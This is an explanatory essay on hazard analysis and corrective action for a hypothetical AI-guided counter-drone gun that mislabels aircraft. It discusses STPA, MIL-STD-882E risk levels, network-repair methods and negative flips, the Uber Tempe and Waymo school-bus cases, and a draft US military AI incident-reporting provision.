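The reference to low sun is a weaker part of the entry, because 35 of the trial's 80 misclassifications happened in daylight, when the identification check was also missing. An analyst who recorded only the low sun might recommend switching the gun off at dusk, which would leave aircraft at risk during the day. Under the Arnold Engineering Development Complex's rules, analysts would probably have to write separate entries for dusk and daylight, because the network mislabels 4.5% of aircraft at dusk but only 0.4% in daylight.

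A safeguard can also make developers complacent. If the misclassification were caused by a line of code that reversed the color channels, a transponder check would protect most aircraft, but an easily corrected mistake would stay in the program. The gun's analysts should therefore still have the code and training data reviewed, and record any development fault they find as a further cause. They can record the missing check without finding such a fault first.

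### Working backward from the loss

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, can identify the missing check without anyone deciding whether the software contains a fault. It builds on Leveson's theory that accidents come from inadequate control. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes STPA's four steps and applies them to software with learned components. It treats the learned model as an inherently unreliable module and looks for ways to protect people from the model's mistakes.

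The gun's analysts would start by naming a loss, such as deaths aboard a friendly aircraft. They would then name a condition that could lead to that loss, such as the gun firing at a friendly aircraft. Negating that condition gives the safety constraint that the gun must not fire at a friendly aircraft.

Next, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The fire-control computer receives the object's position and the network's label, and it commands the gun. A soldier can arm or disarm the computer, and a commander decides when the soldier may do so. The diagram already shows a weakness, since the label is the computer's only information about what the object is.

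The analysts then ask when each command would be unsafe. Mutuel lists four possibilities in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the US Army Aviation and Missile Command's safety office. The table shows them for the command "fire".

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The computer does not give it | An armed drone reaches the airfield |
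| The computer gives it | The target is a friendly aircraft |
| The computer gives it too early, too late or out of sequence | The gun fires at a drone before an aircraft behind it has left the line of fire |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The gun keeps firing after the drone has fallen, and an aircraft flies into the line of fire |

The last two examples could kill people even if the network labeled every object correctly, so an analyst who looked only for causes of misclassification would miss them.

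The final step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about. The entry about low sun and a missing check gives one explanation for firing at a friendly aircraft. The low sun reduced contrast, the network returned "drone", and the computer had no other information to contradict it. To write this entry, the analysts need to know only that the network *can* label an aircraft "drone", not whether the label came from bad training data, the random seed or a picture that no classifier could get right.

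They can then add a safeguard and repeat the steps. If they add a transponder check, they have to consider aircraft that have no transponder. A soldier who must confirm each target may, after approving hundreds of correct labels, approve a wrong one without looking. Hong and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own example, an online assistant that recommends hiking trails. They had planned for an operator to monitor the system on a dashboard, but the analysis showed that nothing ensured the operator would check it regularly or keep paying attention.

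STPA lets analysts protect the aircraft before they know why the label was wrong, though they can keep investigating if they think the answer will help.

### The missing probability

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) compares STPA with failure mode and effects analysis, an older method for improving reliability. Engineers using the older method list how each function can fail, score each failure for severity, likelihood and detectability, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. STPA has no such calculation because it does not focus on reliability, failures or the likelihood of harm.

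This makes it harder to set priorities. For the trail assistant, Hong and colleagues used a language model to help identify 145 possible losses for 20 groups of people and organizations. These led to 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50, and they designed safeguards for three of the 50. They deliberately considered minor harms as well as serious ones, so a team working on a weapon would probably produce a shorter list. The team would still have to rank the items using its own judgment or another method.

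MIL-STD-882E requires a probability level for the gun's possible mishap. Suppose the designers add a transponder check that always works, but 2% of passing aircraft have no working transponder. If the network mislabels those aircraft as often as any others, and no other safeguard exists, the gun will fire at

0.8% × 2% = 0.016%

of aircraft. On the example scale in the standard's appendix, this is a Remote probability, which makes the risk Serious if each shot is fatal. The analysts could instead count mishaps over the life of the gun. If ten aircraft pass each day for ten years, the expected number of aircraft shot down is

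10 × 365 × 10 × 0.00016 ≈ 5.8.

That is in the Frequent band, so the risk is High. Both calculations describe the same gun, network and check. The Department of Defense lets programs choose a measure of exposure, such as flight hours, missile firings or the life of one item, and requires them to document the numerical definitions they use. STPA does not help programs choose this measure.

Both figures could also be too low. Small, old aircraft may be more likely than others to lack a transponder and more likely to look like drones. In that case, the two safeguards would tend to fail on the same aircraft. The 3,000 trials with friendly transponder replies would not reveal this, because every simulated aircraft had a working transponder.

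Counting interlocks, as Appendix B recommends, does not solve the problem. The gun with one transponder check gets a grade of Serious, and it would get the same grade if the check missed half of all aircraft, as long as someone called the check independent and functioning. The analysts still need to measure how often the network is wrong and how often the safeguard fails in the same conditions.

### The Army's adapted risk assessment

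The Army Aviation and Missile Command's safety office certifies that equipment is safe for soldiers to use as intended. According to *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI Enabled Mission Software Applications*, DSIAC's announcement of Mutuel's briefing, the existing risk assessment process can accommodate new technologies, but its techniques and criteria need to change. Mutuel likewise thinks current safety requirements are probably not adapted to systems with AI.

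The office's main proposal is to supplement existing hazard analyses with STPA. Mutuel sets the four steps of STPA beside the eight elements of the MIL-STD-882E process. The causal factors would come from the loss scenarios in the last step of STPA. These scenarios need not involve failures, and Mutuel recommends the method partly because some hazards do not result from failures. Analysts could then enter the low sun and the missing check in the gun's hazard record without calling the wrong label a defect.

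Mutuel also wants to combine the Army's separate assessments of the risk from equipment and the risk from how soldiers use it. For the gun, the designers might assume that nobody will arm it at dusk, while the commander assumes that the designers made it safe at dusk. Each assessment could look acceptable by itself. The two groups would have to compare their assumptions to produce a combined one.

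The office tried STPA on a planned family of Army aircraft and the uncrewed systems they launch. Mutuel reports that the analysis revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases covering several disciplines. This is encouraging, but it does not show that another method would have missed the same problems or that the resulting system was safer.

The office expects to certify AI systems ranging from assistants for human operators to systems whose decisions a person can override. A gun that no one can stop from firing would be outside that range. If its designers let a soldier stop the shot, the gun might qualify, but the analysts would still have to consider whether the soldier had enough time and information to do so.

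By the 2024 briefing, the office had begun updating its software safety regulation, AMCOM Regulation 385-17, to cover AI. The work concerns the steps from setting the level of rigor to determining the software's contribution to system-level risk, which are the steps the gun's analysts have difficulty with. Mutuel does not offer a new risk matrix or a definition of code analysis for a network, and calls system-theoretic methods "not a complete solution".

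The briefing lists AI and machine learning among the subjects for revision F of MIL-STD-882. DeLuca and Vega reported in October 2024 that a working group had identified 62 gaps in revision E and was deciding which to close first. Under revision E, the gun's program has to either get its own tasks and criteria approved or record the default risk.

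## What can corrective action achieve?

The gun program still has to decide what to change, however its analysts describe the cause. After the network has labeled a light aircraft "drone", the obvious choice is to change the network. Engineers can retrain it with the failed cases, search for better values for a few weights, calculate a change that provably corrects chosen pictures, or edit it to change its answer for one input. Each method can correct misclassifications but can also cause new ones.

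### Training the network again

To retrain the network, engineers collect pictures like the one it got wrong, label them correctly, add them to the original training data and train it again from random weights. Fine-tuning is quicker: the engineers keep the existing weights and continue training, mostly on the new pictures.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes the drawbacks of retraining and fine-tuning. Retraining can take days or weeks and requires the original data, which engineers may no longer have. It can also change the network's behavior on any input. Fine-tuning doesn't need the original data, but the network is more likely to forget what it learned from that data. If the gun's engineers fine-tune the network on 500 pictures of light aircraft at dusk, it can lower its loss by labeling every dark picture "aircraft". It would then classify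 the light aircraft correctly but miss drones at dusk.

Longer training sometimes solves the problem. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) describes tests on networks in which researchers had planted flaws. In a few pilot networks, ordinary training corrected 28% to 45% of the affected cases after 1,000 steps and at least 99.85% after 15,000. It changed at most 4 of 16,000 other decisions. But the researchers knew which cases were affected because they had planted the flaws. The gun's engineers have one picture of a light aircraft and have to guess which other aircraft the network would mislabel for the same reason.

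### Negative flips

A network's error rate can fall even though the network makes new mistakes. Suppose an earlier version of the gun's network mislabeled 100 of the 10,000 aircraft in the trial, and the current version corrects 50 of these mistakes but mislabels 30 aircraft that the earlier version got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,870 | 30 |
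| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

The new version mislabels 80 aircraft:

100 − 50 + 30 = 80

The 30 new mistakes are negative flips, meaning inputs that the old version classified correctly and the new one classifies wrongly. The negative flip rate is their share of all the inputs:

30 / 10,000 = 0.3%

The update is probably an improvement overall. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 only about 3% of the time. But if the light aircraft is among the 30, the old version would have labeled it correctly, and the people aboard were safer before the update.

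Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured negative flips on ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-18 twice, changing only the random elements of training. The error rates were almost identical, but the second network got 6.44% of the pictures wrong that the first had got right. A larger network or more training data lowered the overall error rate but did not eliminate the flips.

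| Update | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Same design, with focal distillation | 30.24% | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Larger network | 30.24% | 25.85% | 4.89% |
| Larger network, with focal distillation | 30.24% | 26.53% | 2.92% |
| Twice as many training pictures | 28.58% | 23.65% | 3.98% |
| Twice as many pictures, with focal distillation | 28.45% | 24.77% | 2.85% |

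Focal distillation is a method that Yan and colleagues developed to reduce flips. During training, the program compares the new network's scores for each picture with the old network's and adds a penalty for the difference:

penalty = weight × ½ × (distance between the two sets of scores)²

In the best version, the weight is 6 for pictures that the old network labeled correctly and 1 for the rest. Training therefore pushes the new network harder to match the old one where the old one was right. This slightly raises the error rate, as the table shows.

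Averaging the scores of 16 networks reduced the flip rate further, to 1.70% when both the old and new versions were such averages, but it requires running 16 networks on every picture. Fine-tuning did not eliminate flips. In a test on photographs of plants and animals, Yan and colleagues started both versions from the same previously trained weights and still measured a flip rate of 7.77%.

They also checked whether engineers could predict the flips. A group of networks tended to be uncertain about the pictures that flipped, but it was just as uncertain about many pictures that didn't. The gun's engineers could therefore use uncertainty to choose pictures for extra testing, but couldn't rely on it to find every flip.

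Adding a new label can also cause errors in the existing classes. Suppose the engineers add "bird" because the gun keeps shooting at geese. The network must then separate three classes, and some aircraft that were well within the right side of the old boundary may end up near a new one. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues measured this effect in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) by adding classes to networks trained on part of ImageNet. Without countermeasures, 9.15% of the pictures from the original classes flipped. Their method, which protects the old classes' boundaries during training, reduced this to about 6%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, it reduced the rate from 14.04% to 9.26%.

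Updating a network can also make it less robust to slight changes in a picture that it still labels correctly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls these losses of robustness "robustness negative flips". For example, the old network might label an aircraft correctly even after slight changes to the picture, while the new one labels only the unaltered picture correctly. An engineer who compares labels only on the original test pictures would miss this.

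The engineers could keep both versions and let the gun fire only when both classify the target as a drone. In the example, this rule would prevent all 30 negative flips from causing a shot, though both versions are wrong about 50 aircraft. As with redundant detectors, the gun would also miss more drones.

### Searching for better weights

Some researchers try to avoid side effects by changing only a few weights. *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) introduced Arachne, a tool that does this without retraining. Arachne scores only the weights leading into the last layer, rating each on how much changing it would affect the loss on the misclassified pictures and on how much it contributes to the output. It then selects the weights that no other candidate beats on both scores, usually about five.

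It then tries many sets of new values for those weights. A set scores well if it corrects the misclassified pictures and keeps the labels of 200 correctly classified ones. The best sets guide the next round of guesses, for up to 100 rounds.

Sohn and colleagues first tested Arachne on deliberately undertrained networks. On CIFAR-10, the most common mistake was labeling cats as dogs. Arachne reduced this mistake by 27.5% on the training pictures and 21.3% on the test pictures, but the repaired networks also labeled more dogs as cats. Much of the improvement resembles moving the gun's threshold so that it protects aircraft but misses more drones. The gun's engineers would have to count both kinds of mistake before calling such a change a repair.

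Retraining corrected more pictures in some cases, but it also broke correct ones more often. For birds that the network had labeled "deer", it fixed 75% of the chosen pictures on average, compared with 44% for Arachne. Sohn and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if it fixed at least one picture and broke none of the 200 correct ones. By that standard, Arachne succeeded in 80% of attempts and retraining in 20%.

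They used the word "fault" only for convenience. They wrote that people introduce faults into code, whereas a network's misbehavior emerges from training and developers expect some of it. They left open whether a misbehaving network contains a fault.

More recent tools do better on some networks. *RepTran* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to vision transformers, a newer type of image network. It also looks for neurons that behave differently on correctly and incorrectly classified pictures, and it searches weights in the middle of the network as well as near the end. In tests on 18 kinds of misclassification, such as confusing one particular class with another, it corrected an average of 74.7% of the targeted mistakes, compared with 17.1% for Arachne. Some kinds had only eight test examples, so a single picture could change the result for that kind by 12.5 percentage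 points.

A repair rate is hard to interpret without the number of correct labels that the repair breaks. The gun's network labels 9,920 of 10,000 aircraft correctly. If a repair fixed 60 of the 80 mistakes but broke 1% of the correct labels, the network would mislabel

80 − 60 + 99 = 119

aircraft, which is worse than before.

### Proving that a repair works

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method can guarantee that a repaired network classifies chosen pictures correctly. In an ordinary network, changing a weight can switch later neurons on or off, so its effect on the scores is hard to calculate. Their method keeps two copies of the weights. One copy stays fixed and determines which neurons are active. The other computes the scores, and engineers change one layer of it. Because these changes don't switch any neurons on or off, the scores change in direct proportion to them. Linear programming, a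 standard optimization method, can then find the smallest change that gives every chosen picture the correct label.

Suppose the engineers may change two of the gun's weights, by amounts a and b. On the picture of the light aircraft, the lead of "aircraft" over "drone" is

−0.4 + 0.5a + 0.2b.

The correct answer's lead over "drone" is negative at first, so the network answers "drone". The engineers require a lead of at least 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this, measured by |a| + |b|, is a = 1 and b = 0.

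Now take a picture of a drone that the network already labels correctly. The lead of "drone" over "aircraft" is

0.3 − 0.4a.

With a = 1, this becomes −0.1, so the repair for the light aircraft makes the network mislabel the drone. The engineers can add the drone to their list and require a lead of at least 0.1 there too. The smallest solution is then a = 0.5 and b = 1.25, which gives both pictures the right label but could still flip the label of a picture not on the list.

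The list can also cover infinitely many pictures if they have a simple geometric description. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's example, a network read 96.5% of handwritten digits correctly but only 20% of digits covered in fog. Their method can guarantee the right answer for every amount of fog between a particular clear picture and its foggy version. Linear programming also reveals when no change to the chosen layer can satisfy all the requirements. Ordinary training can't reveal this, because when it fails, a different step size or a longer run might still have worked.

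In their experiments, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the repairs also helped with similar pictures and caused little forgetting. The guarantee, however, covers only the inputs in the requirements, which for the gun are the pictures the engineers thought to include.

### Editing single answers

Model editing began largely with language models, in which engineers may want to change one stored fact. Ishimoto and colleagues describe two methods, ROME and MEND. ROME finds the layer where the network appears to store the fact and writes a new association into it. MEND uses small helper networks to convert the training signal from one example into a weight change.

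Neither method suits the gun well. Someone editing a fact wants the network to give a new answer to one question, however it is phrased, but the gun's engineers need the correction to carry over to new pictures of different aircraft. ROME also relies on facts having a subject and a relation, such as a city and its country, and a picture of the sky has neither.

*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* reports better results for edits to networks that follow known rules. A language model edited the weights to remove planted flaws, and it removed all 16 that it had detected. In the main test, 14 of the repairs introduced no errors, and the other two introduced 2 and 18. The researchers then searched about 20 million more requests for each repair and found no new errors for 12 of the 16. A simpler scripted repair fixed all 18 networks but introduced errors in 6 of them,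 with 5,074 in the worst case.

This shows that precise repair is possible when somebody can state the rule the network should follow. With such a rule, the researchers could check millions of decisions automatically. But for the gun, someone would have to find out what was in each picture.

### Sixteen methods on the same tests

Researchers often test their own repair methods on networks they chose themselves. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods on five image datasets under the same conditions. Unlike some earlier studies, it used separate images for repair and for the final test. In 17 of the 80 combinations, the method did not fit the network, crashed, or lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

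Of the other 63 combinations, only 11 corrected more than 5% of the mistakes without lowering overall accuracy, and 10 of those involved retraining or adjusting the whole network.

| What the method changes | Average share of mistakes corrected | Average negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network, usually through its training | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Selected neurons | 7.32% | 1.72% |
| Selected layers | 5.99% | 0.94% |

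The first column of percentages is a share of the mistakes, while the second is a share of all pictures. If the top row's rates applied to the gun's trial, 12 aircraft would be corrected and 194 newly mislabeled. The gun would probably do better, because most of the tested networks started out much less accurate than the gun's and had more borderline pictures. But the engineers can't assume that a method that corrects more mistakes will produce a safer network.

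Correcting a network's mistakes can introduce new ones. Editable Training trains a network to make later corrections easier. On CIFAR10S, a version of CIFAR-10 with some pictures in gray, the original network mislabeled about 34% of the test pictures. Editable Training corrected 36% of those mistakes, or roughly 12.6% of all the pictures, but caused new mistakes on about 12.4% of all the pictures. Accuracy hardly changed, although the labels on about a quarter of the pictures switched between right and wrong. On three of the other four datasets, the method reduced accuracy by more than 10%.

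The methods worked best on small networks. A method that adjusts all the weights corrected over 70% of the mistakes of a small digit reader, with a negative flip rate of only 0.39%. The same method ruined the large ImageNet network. Arachne did little harm to the ImageNet network but corrected only 0.34% of its mistakes. Ishimoto and colleagues reported much higher rates, partly because they targeted one kind of mistake at a time, whereas You and colleagues counted every mistake in the test set.

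### Where retraining belongs in the order of preference

The Department of Defense ranks risk-reduction measures from most to least effective. Programs should eliminate the hazard if they can, and turn to the next kind of measure when the earlier ones are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough. The gun examples in this table are inferences.

| Rank | Kind of measure | Example for the gun |
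|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a design that eliminates the hazard | Track drones with cameras and have no gun |
| 2 | Alter the design to make a mishap less likely or less severe | Retrain the network |
| 3 | Add engineered features or devices | Block the shot if the target has a friendly transponder |
| 4 | Add warning devices | Sound an alarm when the network's two scores are close |
| 5 | Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Order soldiers to switch the gun off at dusk |

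Retraining fits the second rank best, since the weights are part of the software and changing them can make a mishap less likely. It does not fit the first rank, because the retrained network can still misclassify an aircraft as a drone. The "training" in the fifth rank means training people.

A transponder check appears to reduce risk more than retraining does, even though a strict reading of the order puts retraining first. The next table assumes that retraining halves the rate at which the gun's network mislabels aircraft, that 2% of aircraft have no working transponder, and that every shot is fatal. It uses the standard's example scale for probability.

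| Measure | Share of passing aircraft fired at | Probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | Occasional | High |
| Retraining | 0.4% | Occasional | High |
| Transponder check | 0.016% | Remote | Serious |
| Both | 0.008% | Remote | Serious |

The check makes the gun 50 times safer, and retraining makes it twice as safe. The Department of Defense also requires programs to estimate how much each possible measure would reduce the risk, so the program responsible for the gun could not justify choosing retraining by its rank alone. The ranking is more useful for ruling out weak remedies. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programs should avoid relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment, so an instruction to switch the gun off at dusk would not be enough.

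### Can retraining eliminate the hazard?

The Department of Defense's lowest probability level, Eliminated, means that a mishap is "incapable" of occurring. Under the department's rules, doctrine, warnings, training people and protective equipment cannot justify assigning this level. The drafters do not mention retraining a network, so whether retraining can justify the level depends on the definition.

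Testing can't show that the network meets that definition. If the retrained network labels 3 million representative aircraft without a mistake, engineers can be 95% confident that it mislabels fewer than one in a million. That could support the level Improbable. Testing more aircraft would lower this limit but never bring it to zero. The engineers would also have to repeat the test after the next retraining, because retraining can cause negative flips.

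Provable repair comes closer, because engineers could show that the repaired network cannot label the original picture of the light aircraft "drone", provided the computer works correctly. But the hazard is that the gun fires at a crewed aircraft, and the next aircraft will produce a different picture. To eliminate the hazard by proof, the engineers would need a mathematical description of every picture an aircraft could produce, which is the specification they lacked when they decided to train a network.

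Some networks have simpler inputs, such as one described by Sotoudeh and Thakur that advises an aircraft how to turn based on the relative position of another aircraft. Engineers can state a rule such as "never turn toward an attacker within a certain distance" and repair the network so that it provably satisfies the rule at every position within that distance. This is a much stronger guarantee than a test result. But if a faulty sensor reported the wrong position, the aircraft could still turn toward the attacker even though the network satisfied the rule.

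Engineers can completely remove some causes of misclassification. If the code reversed the color channels, a programmer can correct the line and show that the channels are now in order. Engineers can then mark this cause as removed in the hazard record, but the gun may still fire at an aircraft for other reasons. It may also do so if the designers take the network out of the weapon and let a soldier choose the targets, since soldiers also mistake aircraft for drones. If the designers removed the gun, they could assign this hazard the level Eliminated.

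After the gun enters service, the Department of Defense requires the program office to track changes to the software and to have the risk accepted again if it turns out to be higher than previously thought. Retraining the network changes the software, so the office should look at the negative flips as well as the new error rate, and check whether the flips cluster among aircraft of one kind or at one time of day.

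### Changing labels in Tempe

Two accounts from civilian road safety show what happens when corrective action extends beyond the labels. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

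The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software first labeled her a vehicle, then switched several times among "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It never labeled her a pedestrian. The car was traveling at about 45 miles per hour and was more than 100 meters away when it detected her. Hard braking could have stopped it in about 30 meters.

The wrong labels mattered because of how Uber's engineers had designed the rest of the software. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as stationary or as traveling along the next lane, although she was steadily crossing the road. The engineers had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

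The software detected the danger of a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. The designers had included a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking. The operator was supposed to step in, but she had been looking at her phone.

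The Board included the changing labels in its account of the crash, but gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

Uber's later changes match this broader diagnosis. Uber made the software keep an object's history when its label changes, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber replayed the sensor data through the new software, it recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian and would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The replay does not show how much each change contributed. But keeping the object's history would help even with an imperfect classifier, because a car can avoid something crossing its path without knowing what it is.

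### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around such a bus. The car had stopped at first and then driven across the front of the bus.

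In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles because their software could lead them to pass a stopped school bus. The recall notice described the defect by this behavior, so no one had to identify a bad weight or even establish that a network had mislabeled anything. US vehicle safety law makes this easy because its definition of a defect includes a defect in "performance". The Atlanta car had stopped before it moved off, so it may have failed at deciding when to go rather than at recognizing the bus.

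Waymo's remedy was new software, which it had installed in the affected vehicles by 17 November, before it filed the recall. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars kept passing its stopped buses after the update. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

Waymo's case shows why MIL-STD-882E requires programs to validate a measure as well as verify it. A company can easily verify that every vehicle has received an update, but to validate the update, it has to find out whether the vehicles now stop for buses on the road. The later reports from Austin are evidence that the November update did not fully solve the problem, although they do not show whether it made violations less frequent.

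### Reporting incidents in the US military

A proposal in Congress would have the US military collect reports of similar problems in its own AI systems. A House Armed Services subcommittee included it in draft text for the annual defense policy bill, H.R. 8800, which it released on 27 May 2026. The provision was still a draft when the law firm Wiley described it on 2 June in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), and the full committee planned to consider it two days later.

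Under the draft, an event would count as an incident if an AI system caused unintended harm or could foreseeably have done so, operated outside approved limits, or performed materially worse. Nobody would have to find a fault first. If the gun shot at the light aircraft, that would be an incident whether the cause was missing data, an ambiguous picture or a reversed color channel. A near miss could also count, for example if the network classified the aircraft as a drone and only the transponder check stopped the shot.

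The wording about performance is less clear for a network that has always made mistakes. If the gun's network mislabels 0.8% of aircraft every year, its performance has not become worse. An update that introduced many negative flips among small aircraft might qualify, even if the overall error rate fell. The draft also covers vulnerabilities, which include systemic issues that could create safety risks. A tendency to confuse small aircraft with drones at dusk would seem to fit, even before the gun has harmed anyone.

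The corrective action program would track, analyze and remedy the problems that people report, and share the lessons. This could help with rare mistakes. A single airfield might see one autogyro in ten years, but reports from many airfields could show that the network often mislabels autogyros. Developers could then collect pictures of autogyros and test each new version of the network on them.

Contractors would have some reason not to report. The draft protects people who report in good faith from adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", which Wiley considers weaker protection than contractors may hope for. A developer who reports that an update has made the gun more dangerous to small aircraft could still lose the contract if officials found another reason. Wiley also notes that the draft does not define "harm" or make clear who would have to report.
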